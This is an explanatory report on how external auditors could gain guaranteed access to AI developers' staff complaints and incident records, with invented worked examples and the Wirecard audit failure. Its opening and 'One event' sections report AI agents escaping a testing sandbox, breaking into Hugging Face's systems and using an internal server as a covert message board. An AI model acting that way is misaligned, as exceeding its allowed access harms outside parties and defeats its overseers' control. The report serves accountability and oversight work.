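# Access rights of external auditors to internal complaints and safety incident records at AI developers

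## External audits and the records AI developers keep about their own problems

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside person or body gathers evidence about the company and then gives a conclusion on a claim the company makes or on whether it complies with a law or policy. The claims concern safety, such as that a model passed certain tests before release or that the company looks into every serious failure. Much of the evidence for or against these claims is in records that the developer writes and stores. Incident records describe failures and near-failures of a model, safeguard or process. Complaints are concerns or allegations about safety, conduct or retaliation that workers raise through any internal route, whether or not anyone later upholds them. An auditor sees this material if the developer chooses to hand it over, or if a law or contract requires it to.

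External auditors' access to developers' internal records became a pressing question in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers independently) escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier, and that Anthropic and Meta had since said their own models hacked real systems during testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent observers evaluate its most powerful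 models, and Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. California was by then suing the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Auditors would need the developer's own records to check such a number, or the date on which staff first noticed trouble.

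### What an auditor concludes, and from what

The closest general model for a safety audit is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for examining matters other than past financial results. Suppose a developer claims that in the first half of the year it reviewed every serious safeguard failure within seven days. The auditor judges this claim against criteria, here the developer's written incident policy, including its definition of "serious". The evidence might be tickets, timestamps and interviews. The auditor then reports a conclusion to people who cannot check the claim themselves, such as a regulator or a large customer.

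Assurance is the confidence that such a conclusion gives its readers, and it can be reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states an opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests the claim is materially wrong. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which governs audits of accounts, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

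Under the same standard, an error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For safety claims, the test would have to cover more than economic decisions, since a near miss that caused no loss might still change a regulator's view of a model.

Evidence has to be both sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. If a developer gives an auditor 300 closed tickets, that may seem like enough, but if the incident team picked them, the auditor can learn little from them about the tickets the team left out.

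The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements. A company's claim that it reviewed *every* serious failure is false if one failure never reached its list of failures, and an auditor can check each listed item without finding this out. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to compare it with something else.

### Who examines developers

Several kinds of scrutiny with similar names require very different records. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. The tester needs the model and suitable computing equipment, but little or nothing from the company's files. Some writers use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of models or of the organisations that run them. Most outside work has been model evaluation in the narrower sense. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal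 audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that assurance at the leading developers extended to company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover AI companies as well as their models. It describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The paper argues that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, so tests of a model in isolation cannot settle every claim about safety. A model could pass all its tests at a company whose staff routinely dismiss alerts about it. The paper therefore recommends giving auditors access to governance records and staff interviews, in proportion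 to the audit's scope and the confidence it aims for. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do such audits. The paper also concedes that the two highest of its four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The top level would be strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

An incident investigation starts from one event and works back to its causes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis after the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. An investigation like this can establish a great deal about that week, but not whether something similar happened at another time, such as in March.

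An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for a period, with access meant to resemble an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the appeal is being able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It added that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have. Practice therefore varies, and researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that OpenAI's version gave far narrower access than the company had promised.

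Being external does not make evaluators independent, since they usually sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's 2026 laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

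Internal auditors, by contrast, are employed or contracted by the company to check its governance, risk management and controls. They report directly to the board, so they do not depend on the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues note that internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks and by design has unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders have. However, its findings go to the board first, and the public may never learn them. External auditors have to request internal audit reports, as they do other company records.

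### One event and the records it leaves

The example below of how the records arise is invented, but part of its sequence of events comes from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Companies differ in who holds which permissions, so the ones in the example are only plausible.

When monitoring software at a developer flags an agent for probing machines it has no reason to contact during a coding test, it automatically generates an alert with the time, the machine name and a link to the transcript of the agent's actions. Nobody normally edits these alerts, but the engineers who run the monitoring decide what triggers them, which ones to mute and how long the system keeps them. A relevant alert may therefore never fire, or may expire after ninety days. The on-call responders see the alerts, as does the security team if it looks, but hardly anyone else does.

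The responder on duty reads the transcript, decides that the agent is only trying to finish its task, and opens a low-severity ticket with a note that the test can continue. Anyone on the response team can change the severity, merge the ticket with another or close it. The ticketing system keeps a history of these changes, but a spreadsheet exported for an auditor may well not include it. Security and infrastructure staff can read the ticket, while senior managers see only a weekly count. At this company, only tickets above a certain severity go on the formal incident list and lead to a written review, so one person's judgement in the middle of the night largely determines whether the event officially counts as an incident.

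On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a sweep of network ports in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents that were using an internal software server as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the server failed. Another internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know that it existed, according to OpenAI. An auditor who asked only for formally opened security incidents might have started with the 5 July incident and missed both earlier observations.

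In the invented case, an engineer on the testing team reads the ticket the next day. He thinks the severity is too low and suspects that his manager kept the test running to protect a release date, so he writes to the company's internal reporting address. A compliance officer enters his complaint in the register (the full list of complaints received, with date, subject, handling and outcome) and chooses its category. If she files it as a disagreement with a manager, an auditor who asks for safety complaints will not get it. Compliance, personnel and legal staff can see the entry, and the compliance officer can amend it, but the engineer can do neither. If he had only complained to a colleague in a chat message, there would be no entry in the register and no one assigned to answer him.

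Real complaints are hard to follow from outside for much the same reasons. Fried and Sabin reported that OpenAI was still rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026. Two months later, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter who said that security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays that report and the company's reply that separate, restricted systems protect its most sensitive projects. Both accounts could be accurate. An outsider would need the complaints and the notes on their handling to find out how the company weighed the warnings.

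Because the engineer has accused a manager, the developer's chief lawyer hires an outside law firm. The firm's lawyers interview the engineer, the responder and the manager, collect their messages, and write interview notes, a chronology and a memorandum. Only the lawyers can edit this file. The chief lawyer and perhaps two or three executives read it, but the engineer does not. It may be the fullest account of the event, since it combines the technical evidence with what people said and did about it. It is also the record an auditor is least likely to see, because the company can claim legal privilege, which lets it withhold certain communications with its lawyers and work prepared for litigation. Technical experts can also work close to the boundary of what privilege covers. In its response to the July break-in, OpenAI relied on outside counsel and on experts it had retained to assist counsel,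 including the security firm CrowdStrike.

Six weeks after the alert, the head of safety drafts half a page for a committee of the board, and the chief lawyer and the chief executive's office revise it. The final text lists one unauthorised network event, contained, with no effect on customers, and one related staff concern, investigated and closed. Directors and a few executives see it, and the company secretary files it with the minutes. Even if all of this is true, the directors do not learn that the test kept running, or that the engineer and the responder disagreed about how serious the event was.

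An auditor who holds all of these records can run checks that no single record allows. Matching alerts against tickets shows which alerts nobody opened a ticket for. Comparing the ticket's edit history with the date of the complaint shows whether someone raised the severity only after the engineer objected. The auditor can also compare the number of complaints in the register with the number of staff concerns that reached the board. An auditor who has only the half-page summary can do none of this and has to trust the developer about what the summary leaves out.

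## What a guaranteed right of access is, and the argument for one

Unless a law or contract already specifies what an auditor can see, the developer decides whether the auditor gets all of these records or only the half-page for the board. Under a right of access, the developer has a duty to show the auditor certain records and let the auditor question certain people, even when it would rather not. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "access", since a developer can choose to show an auditor many records that the auditor has no right to see.

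### The parts of the right

If a contract gives the right of access only to the audit firm's own staff, the developer can object to each outside specialist the firm brings in. Auditing an AI company may require specialists in security, biology and employment matters. A safer contract gives the right to the lead auditor and to anyone the lead auditor appoints who accepts the confidentiality terms.

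The wording also has to specify which records and people the right covers. A clause covering "incident reports" would have missed the event in the invented example, because its ticket was rated too low in severity to require a written review. A clause that defined records by their content would cover it, by including any alert, ticket, transcript or review about a failure or near-failure, whatever the developer calls it.

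The agreement must set the period that the records cover and the date by which the auditor gets them. An auditor who receives the complaint register the day before signing the audit report can do little with it. Brundage and colleagues ask for prompt answers to follow-up questions and quick access to updated material after significant changes. The agreement should also require the developer to keep records, because a yearly audit comes too late for an alert that the system deletes after ninety days.

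Someone must also decide what is relevant. A developer making that decision can leave out an awkward ticket while sincerely believing it has nothing to do with the audit, but an auditor with no limits can demand everything the company has ever written. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation for disputes over the scope or burden of a request, which in practice lets the auditor ask first and the developer object afterwards.

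Finally, a refusal has to have consequences for the developer, because otherwise its duty to give access is hard to distinguish from voluntary cooperation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and auditing standards have their own rules for missing evidence.

A clause with all these parts might read as follows. The lead auditor and its appointed specialists may inspect every record of a failure or near-failure from January to June, and every entry in the complaint register for those months, including entries that staff have closed, merged or reclassified. They may interview any employee in private. Within five working days, the developer must either supply what they ask for or take its objection to a named mediator, who decides within another five. If the developer still refuses, the auditor describes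 in its report what is missing.

Few developers will refuse an auditor outright, so cooperative ones are a more useful test of the definition. Suppose a developer answers every question truthfully but volunteers nothing. The auditor asks whether any severe safeguard failure happened in March, and the developer says no, because the responder on duty rated the event as minor. Even if every answer is true, the auditor could end up with the wrong picture, because its right to answers doesn't include a right to the lists it needs to work out what to ask. To meet the definition, the developer would have to hand over the complaint register and a full export of alerts and tickets without waiting to be asked.

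Another developer opens all its files but chooses which employees the auditor can interview. The auditor can read an incident ticket, but the engineer who thought its severity rating was too low is not on the interview list. This developer has granted a right of access to documents but not to staff. The auditor can partly make up for this by taking names from the tickets and asking to interview those employees. If the developer refuses, the auditor can learn what staff never wrote down only from the people management chose.

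The last developer grants access to every file and every employee, but may revoke it at will. Its auditor may well see more, at least for a while, than an auditor with a narrow but enforceable right. But the auditor has only a permission, and the developer can end the audit as soon as the auditor starts asking about a particular manager. An auditor who knows this may ask more gently, for the same reason that evaluators are cautious, according to Bauer-Kahan. A right can also end. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to state the conditions under which the developer may restrict or revoke access, and a leak by the auditor would be an obvious one. Because the agreement fixes those conditions in advance, the developer cannot revoke access just because it has changed its mind.

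### The argument for a right

The usual case for guaranteeing access rests on four premises:

- An auditor's conclusion is only as good as the evidence for it.
- Complaints and incident records hold unfavourable evidence that other sources lack.
- The developer has reason to withhold that evidence.
- An auditor cannot request a record that it does not know exists.

If all of these are true, an auditor that depends on the developer's goodwill will tend to miss the worst evidence and reach conclusions that are too favourable.

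Because conclusions depend on evidence, an auditor with thin evidence must either ask for more or claim less. One sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An auditor can honestly reach that conclusion without a complaint register. The argument for guaranteed access therefore does not support a right to see everything in every audit. It applies when the developer or a regulator wants a conclusion about the company, for instance that it reviews every serious failure.

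### What insiders know

The argument for a guaranteed right of access depends mostly on the empirical claim that complaints and incident records hold evidence missing elsewhere. AI developers publish little about the complaints they receive, so the best available data are about corporate fraud.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. No other method, including external audit, first exposed more than about 5%, although 83% of the victim organisations had external audits of their accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

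The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors. *Why Auditors Rarely Find Fraud*, published by ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, points out that audits of accounts are not designed to detect fraud. The median loss in the ACFE's cases was $104,000, which would be immaterial in a large company's accounts. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the type of fraud closest to an auditor's job. The sample also includes only frauds that someone discovered and an examiner chose to submit. The figures are good evidence that people inside an organisation know about wrongdoing that formal checks miss, but weaker evidence that an auditor with access to the tips would have caught more of it.

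The same study found that once someone had discovered a fraud, management learned of it in 64% of cases, internal audit in 45%, and the external auditor in 9%. Many of these frauds were probably too small to matter to the external auditor, but even so, external auditors seem not to hear about fraud by default.

The ACFE's data start from known frauds, whereas professors Stephen Stubben (University of Utah) and Kyle Welch (George Washington University) started from more than 900 listed companies. They summarize their study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They obtained records from the companies' internal reporting systems, without names or the text of any report. They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of employee reports, and compared this with the lawsuits and settlements that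 followed.

A one-standard-deviation increase in use of these systems was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, companies with many reports should have had more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found no sign that active use led to more reports to regulators, and they conclude that internal reports give managers useful information early enough to act on.

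This is a correlation, and a well-run company might both encourage its staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. The companies with active systems were in fact more profitable, and in a subsample, companies with weaker governance used their systems less. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management (adjusting the accounts to flatter profits) also used their systems less. Stubben and Welch suggest that such companies may choose not to promote internal reporting, or that reporting may prevent the manipulation, but the data don't show which. Another limitation is that the study concerns reports held by managers, who can act on a problem directly, whereas an auditor can only report it.

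Auditors should be as suspicious of a short complaint register as of a long one. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, found that when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, almost nobody reported it, and participants misbehaved more often than they did with no reporting system at all. The result may not hold for employees, who have careers to protect, but an auditor who finds an empty register should at least interview staff before taking it as good news.

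### A warning that reached the auditor

The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that a complaint can be valuable but that access alone achieves little. In June 2020 the company announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report*, a review by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, of how German supervisors handled the case. The audit firm EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for a decade.

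More than three years earlier, a whistleblower had alleged that accounts were manipulated and that Wirecard staff in India had tried to bribe an auditor. Wirecard's board commissioned a separate anti-fraud team at EY to investigate, under the code name Project Ring, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. Christian Muth, the head of EY's forensic team in Germany, later told a parliamentary committee that he had seen indications of forgery and had sent colleagues "angry messages" about the red flags. EY had this warning before it approved the company's accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Ignored Its Own Investigator’s Warnings of Wirecard Fraud* (2021).

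The German parliament appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach, whose team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reported that he found serious shortcomings in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2014 to 2016. According to BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*, EY signed off the 2016 accounts although its audit had raised some 20 issues, a few of which substantially affected the figures. Extracts published by the investors' group European Investors show that the parliamentary committee relied largely on Wambach's work in concluding that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures. EY has argued that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and NZ Herald reported EY Germany's statement that its staff had acted professionally and in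 good faith.

The whistleblower's complaint concerned India, while the missing €1.9 billion was supposed to have come from payments that partner firms in Asia handled for Wirecard. The complaint was a good lead, though not proof that the cash was missing, and it supports the claim that complaints contain evidence an auditor would not otherwise have. But EY had the lead and still issued a clean opinion, so a right to see complaints would have added little here. EY needed a reason to follow up the lead and to withhold its signature until it had an answer.

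### Reasons to withhold, and records nobody asks for

Complaints can delay a release, support a lawsuit or bring in a regulator, so a developer has motives for keeping them from outsiders. Even organisations that are victims of fraud sometimes keep it quiet. In the ACFE's study, 35% of those that did not refer a fraud to the police or prosecutors gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A developer whose own conduct is in question has more to lose than they did. Welch and Stubben (2020) write in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that some managers who see a high number of reports as a bad sign have ignored reports, retaliated against staff or changed the hotline's phone number.

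Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold records, such as protecting the people who complained or keeping security details secret. The argument still holds in these cases, because a missing record leaves the same gap in the auditor's evidence, and makes the auditor's conclusions less reliable, whatever the developer's motive. These reasons are relevant to how the auditor should see a record, including whether names should be removed first.

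An auditor can ask for "all incident records" without knowing what is among them, but the developer runs the search using its own categories, and the auditor cannot tell from the results what the search missed. Even an honest search can miss a lot. A request to the OpenAI leaders who handled the July break-in would probably not have turned up the May sighting of the message board, because they did not know about it. To check whether the results are complete, an auditor needs raw alerts, chat messages or interviews with people the incident team did not suggest.

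Together, the premises show that an auditor's conclusions about a company are unreliable if the company controls which complaints and incidents the auditor sees. The argument for a guaranteed right also depends on other people having to rely on those conclusions without being able to check them. This is plausible for regulators and the public, but much less so for a developer that commissions a private review for its own use.

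### Objections

Many complaints are trivial, and an auditor's time is expensive, but research by Welch and Stubben suggests that the usual ways of filtering out the trivial ones also discard valuable reports. By 2020 they had data on more than two million reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Second-hand reports, which many compliance officers discount, were more likely than first-hand ones to contain information that helped prevent lawsuits and fines, because people tend to report their own small grievances, such as a broken thermostat, first-hand and a colleague's serious misconduct second-hand. Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers told Welch and Stubben that some employees write very little because they want to see who will come and talk to them.

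The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines and has a commercial interest in such findings, and they cover ordinary companies. An AI developer's register could contain more noise or less. Either way, the more important question is who sorts the entries. An auditor with the full register can quickly set aside complaints about thermostats and choose which entries to pursue. If the developer sorts the register first, the auditor can't tell whether it removed a complaint about a thermostat or a warning about a model.

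Regulators can compel answers and the press can publish, so either might be a better recipient of complaints than auditors. The Wirecard case gives some support to the press, since the Financial Times was reporting that the company's accounts were false while EY was still approving them. The authorities did worse, and a ban they imposed even lent weight to Wirecard's claim that others were manipulating its share price, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021) reported that the parliamentary inquiry had concluded in its final report that the Finance Ministry failed to detect the fraud.

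These recipients learn different things, and none is reliable enough to replace the others. A regulator or journalist usually hears from someone who has decided to take the risk of raising a concern outside the company. Many concerns never get that far. Whistleblowers in the ACFE's study who bypassed the formal reporting channels most often went first to their direct supervisor. An auditor with a right to the register can see concerns that staff would never have taken to a reporter, and can compare them with the incident records, which few journalists could do. However, some staff may stop complaining internally if they know that outsiders will read what they write. Brundage and colleagues treat legal protection for whistleblowers as a complement to auditing, since a company is less likely to mislead its auditor if its staff can safely tell the government about it.

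It is also possible to doubt that paperwork matters at all if the auditor can test the model itself. Brundage and colleagues answer this with what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the flagship model while a riskier internal one goes unexamined.
- The developer changes a filter, tool or monitoring threshold after the test, so that the result no longer describes the system in use.
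- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when software chains a model's harmless-looking steps into a harmful task.
- The public product is secure but the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

Incident records can expose each of these because they come from systems as staff actually run them. An auditor who reads an alert about an internal agent, for example, learns that the agent exists. Testing is still better evidence for a claim that a model cannot do something, and a complaint would at most give the auditor a reason to run another test.

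### How two proposals treat complaints and incidents

Brundage and colleagues match the access auditors get to the confidence the audit is supposed to give. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short review of one system to permanent verification, and each level adds to the access given at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Company records and people | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
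|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements by management, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Safety documentation, records of governance decisions, information on previous incidents, interviews across several functions | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
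| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages on safety and security | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams; inspections and interviews at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

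The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

At the recommended floor, an auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and need not see any incident records. AAL-2 adds "information on previous incidents", which could mean a full export of tickets or a one-page summary. The auditor gets authority to examine whatever it likes only at AAL-3. That authority comes close to a right in the sense above and would cover a complaint register, though AAL-3 doesn't name one. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult today, but much of the difficulty seems to come from its other requirements, such as tamper-proof accounting of computing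 power and continuous automated monitoring of models. Showing an auditor a complaint register requires none of that technology, so a developer could allow it in an AAL-2 audit.

The paper's appendix of access types is more specific about incidents than about complaints. It lists internal incident reports, system logs, request tickets, escalation threads, and emails and messages about safety-relevant events, which together would cover most of the records in the invented example. The only complaints it lists are bug reports and safety complaints from users, not complaints from staff. An auditor working from the appendix might still learn of a staff complaint through an escalation thread, an interview, or one of the "casual conversations" with employees that it includes. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the omission is unlikely to be deliberate, but a developer that copied the list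 into a contract would not have to give the auditor a register of staff complaints.

The paper does draw on what staff know for the highest levels of assurance, where it proposes protected whistleblowing channels and bounties to help reveal whether a company has withheld information. These depend on an employee choosing to come forward during the audit. With the register, an auditor could also learn about a complaint made two years ago by an employee who got no answer and has since left.

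Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal auditors, sort information by kind instead of by level of confidence. Structural information covers governance frameworks, safety policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports, system documentation and the design of controls. Operational information includes incident records, staff interviews and the outputs of internal tests. Technical information includes logs, monitoring systems and code. The paper's summary of the four categories does not list complaints, though they would fit most naturally beside incident records and interviews.

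These categories matter more for an external auditor than for an internal one, who by design can see everything. If a developer agreed to share only structural and procedural information, the auditor would get its incident policy, its escalation chart and perhaps a quarterly report, but no incident records. Operational information would add the tickets but not the alerts, which come from monitoring systems and count as technical information. Without the alerts, the auditor could not check whether every alert that deserved a ticket had received one. Gomez and colleagues warn that technical access improves the assurance but also raises the risk to information security, and they suggest managing that risk with tiered access and clean rooms (controlled environments for viewing sensitive material). For incident records, it might be enough to let the auditor compare alert times and ticket numbers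 on the developer's premises, without taking away any code or model weights.

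## Access to internal complaints and employee allegations

Brundage et al. and Gomez et al. leave open what an auditor should get from a developer's complaint system. That depends on what the auditor wants to find out, because it needs different records to determine whether an allegation is true, whether the developer handled it properly, or whether the complaint channel works, meaning that staff with a serious concern would use it and get a response.

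The engineer in the invented example complained that his manager kept a test running to protect a release date. The complaint is mainly useful for deciding where to look. To find out whether the engineer is right, the auditor needs the alert, the ticket and its edit history, the manager's messages from that week, and interviews with everyone involved. Gathering this evidence is slow, and an auditor that is only checking how quickly the developer responds to complaints can skip it.

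To judge whether the developer handled the complaint properly, an auditor needs the case file. It should show when the complaint arrived, who classified it, whether the investigator reported to the accused manager, whom the investigator interviewed, why the case was closed and what the developer told the engineer. If the investigator never spoke to the responder, the investigation was poor even if the manager turns out to be innocent.

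An auditor cannot tell from case files alone whether a complaints channel works, because the worst failures are complaints that nobody made or nobody wrote down. Three well-documented files offered by a developer show only that it can handle three complaints well. To assess the channel, the auditor needs the whole register, other lists to compare it with, data on what happened to people after they complained, and some measure of whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

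### What the auditor should receive

The register should include closed, withdrawn and unsubstantiated complaints. "Unsubstantiated" means that an investigator did not find enough evidence, not that the complaint was false. If four people separately complain that a team ignores alerts, and an investigator closes each complaint for lack of proof, only someone who sees all four will notice the pattern.

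The auditor also needs the triage rules, because they determine what kind of file a complaint produces. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate processes for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Reports of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's AI policies, go to an investigator who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to decide whether someone broke a law or policy. Safety concerns, such as noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework, go to the compliance team and subject experts, who check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check is "not considered a formal investigation", so an auditor who asked OpenAI for its investigation files might receive no records of safety concerns.

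The auditor should use the register to choose which full files to read. Suppose a register has 60 entries and the developer mishandled five of them. An auditor who picks 15 files at random has about a 22% chance of missing all five (45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57 × 41/56). With 30 files, the chance falls below 3%. Registers of safety complaints are probably short enough for an auditor to read every serious case and sample only the rest.

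Outcomes and dates let the auditor check whether a developer keeps its promises. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended. Timestamps would show whether the company meets these targets and whether it takes longer to respond to safety concerns than to other complaints.

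Auditors need to search separately for claims of retaliation, because a developer may have filed them as disputes about pay or performance. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports people in the AI industry who raise concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This may be partly because most people complain internally first. OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after an investigation of certain kinds of complaint closes, but a poor rating at the next annual review could come months later. An auditor should see ratings, transfers and departures for everyone who complained, for at least a year afterwards.

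Settlements and exit agreements show which former employees might be afraid to talk. In its answers to a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but leave people free to talk internally or to regulators. It also wrote that it has non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agreed to one. An external auditor is neither a regulator nor clearly internal, so a former employee with such a clause might reasonably stay silent. The auditor needs the wording of these agreements, and ideally a written release from the developer.

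The auditor should see what the board received about complaints, as well as earlier drafts if it can get them. If the compliance officer's draft mentions a disagreement over severity and the final version does not, the auditor can ask who removed it and why.

### An invented example: 14, 22 and 31

In this invented case, an auditor is checking a developer's claim that its board hears about every complaint. The board's summary for January to June shows 14 complaints. The legal department holds 22 files for the same months, and the outside company that runs the hotline logged 31 contacts. These numbers could all be correct, since a contact, a file and a complaint are different things.

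The auditor starts with the hotline log, which it gets directly from the provider, because it is the longest list and the one the developer has the least chance to edit. Of the 31 contacts, six are follow-ups from people who had already reported something, two are test calls by the compliance team, and one is a question about parental leave. The auditor can legitimately exclude all nine, which leaves 22 separate concerns.

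The legal department also has 22 files, but when the auditor matches the entries one by one, it finds that only 17 of the hotline concerns have a legal file. Of the other five files, two belong to hotline complaints from December, before the log begins, and three arrived through managers or by letter. These files are innocent too, but because they bring the total to 22, an auditor who compared only the totals would miss the five hotline concerns that have no legal file.

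One of those five came in on 30 June and the legal department opened a file on 2 July, so the discrepancy is only a matter of timing. Three went to the personnel department as employment disputes. The auditor reads them and finds that two are about holiday pay. In the third, an engineer says she got a poor review after refusing to sign off a safety test. This is a retaliation claim and belongs on the register, even if the person who classified it made an honest mistake. The last concern has no file anywhere. An anonymous caller said that someone had changed a test result before a release, and the compliance team closed the report the same day as too vague. OpenAI's policy likewise warns that the company may be unable to investigate a vague report further. In this case, though, the hotline provider could have passed questions back to the caller, and nobody asked any.

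The auditor then compares the 22 legal files with the 14 complaints in the board's summary, and finds these reasons for the difference of eight:

| Difference | What the auditor finds | Is it innocent? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Three engineers complained about the same release, and the summary counts this as one complaint | Yes, if the board knew that three people had complained |
| 2 | The complaints from December were in the previous summary | Yes, once the auditor has found them there |
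| 1 | The complainant withdrew | Only if the complainant confirms having done so freely |
| 2 | The investigator closed the cases as unsubstantiated | No, unless the summary states that it leaves such cases out |
| 1 | A former employee alleged retaliation and signed a settlement | No, since the board would want to know about this |

The auditor counted 23 complaints from these six months that belong on the register. The board's 14 entries cover 16 of them. Only one of the other seven, from 30 June, is missing for a clearly innocent reason, so the claim that the board hears about every complaint is false. The other six include both allegations of retaliation and the only allegation that someone altered a test result. They may have been left out without any intent to hide them. One clerk may have followed a rule that the board sees only open or substantiated cases, while another may have sent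 anything about performance reviews to the personnel department.

The comparison requires a list that the developer does not write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for having a reporting channel run by an outside provider, so an auditor of any of these companies could ask for the provider's log. All three lists in the example could still miss the same complaint.

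### Hard cases

If a researcher writes in a chat channel with 200 members that a safeguard doesn't work, and does nothing else, this counts as a complaint, but no register will include it. An auditor can't read every message but can search a few channels in the weeks around known incidents, pick out messages that a manager saw, and check whether the manager passed them on. OpenAI's policy requires managers to escalate issues promptly, so at OpenAI this would also test compliance. But the same policy describes normal discussion as often the best place for safety concerns. Many concerns will therefore stay in chat by design, and an auditor who looks only at the register will underestimate how worried staff are.

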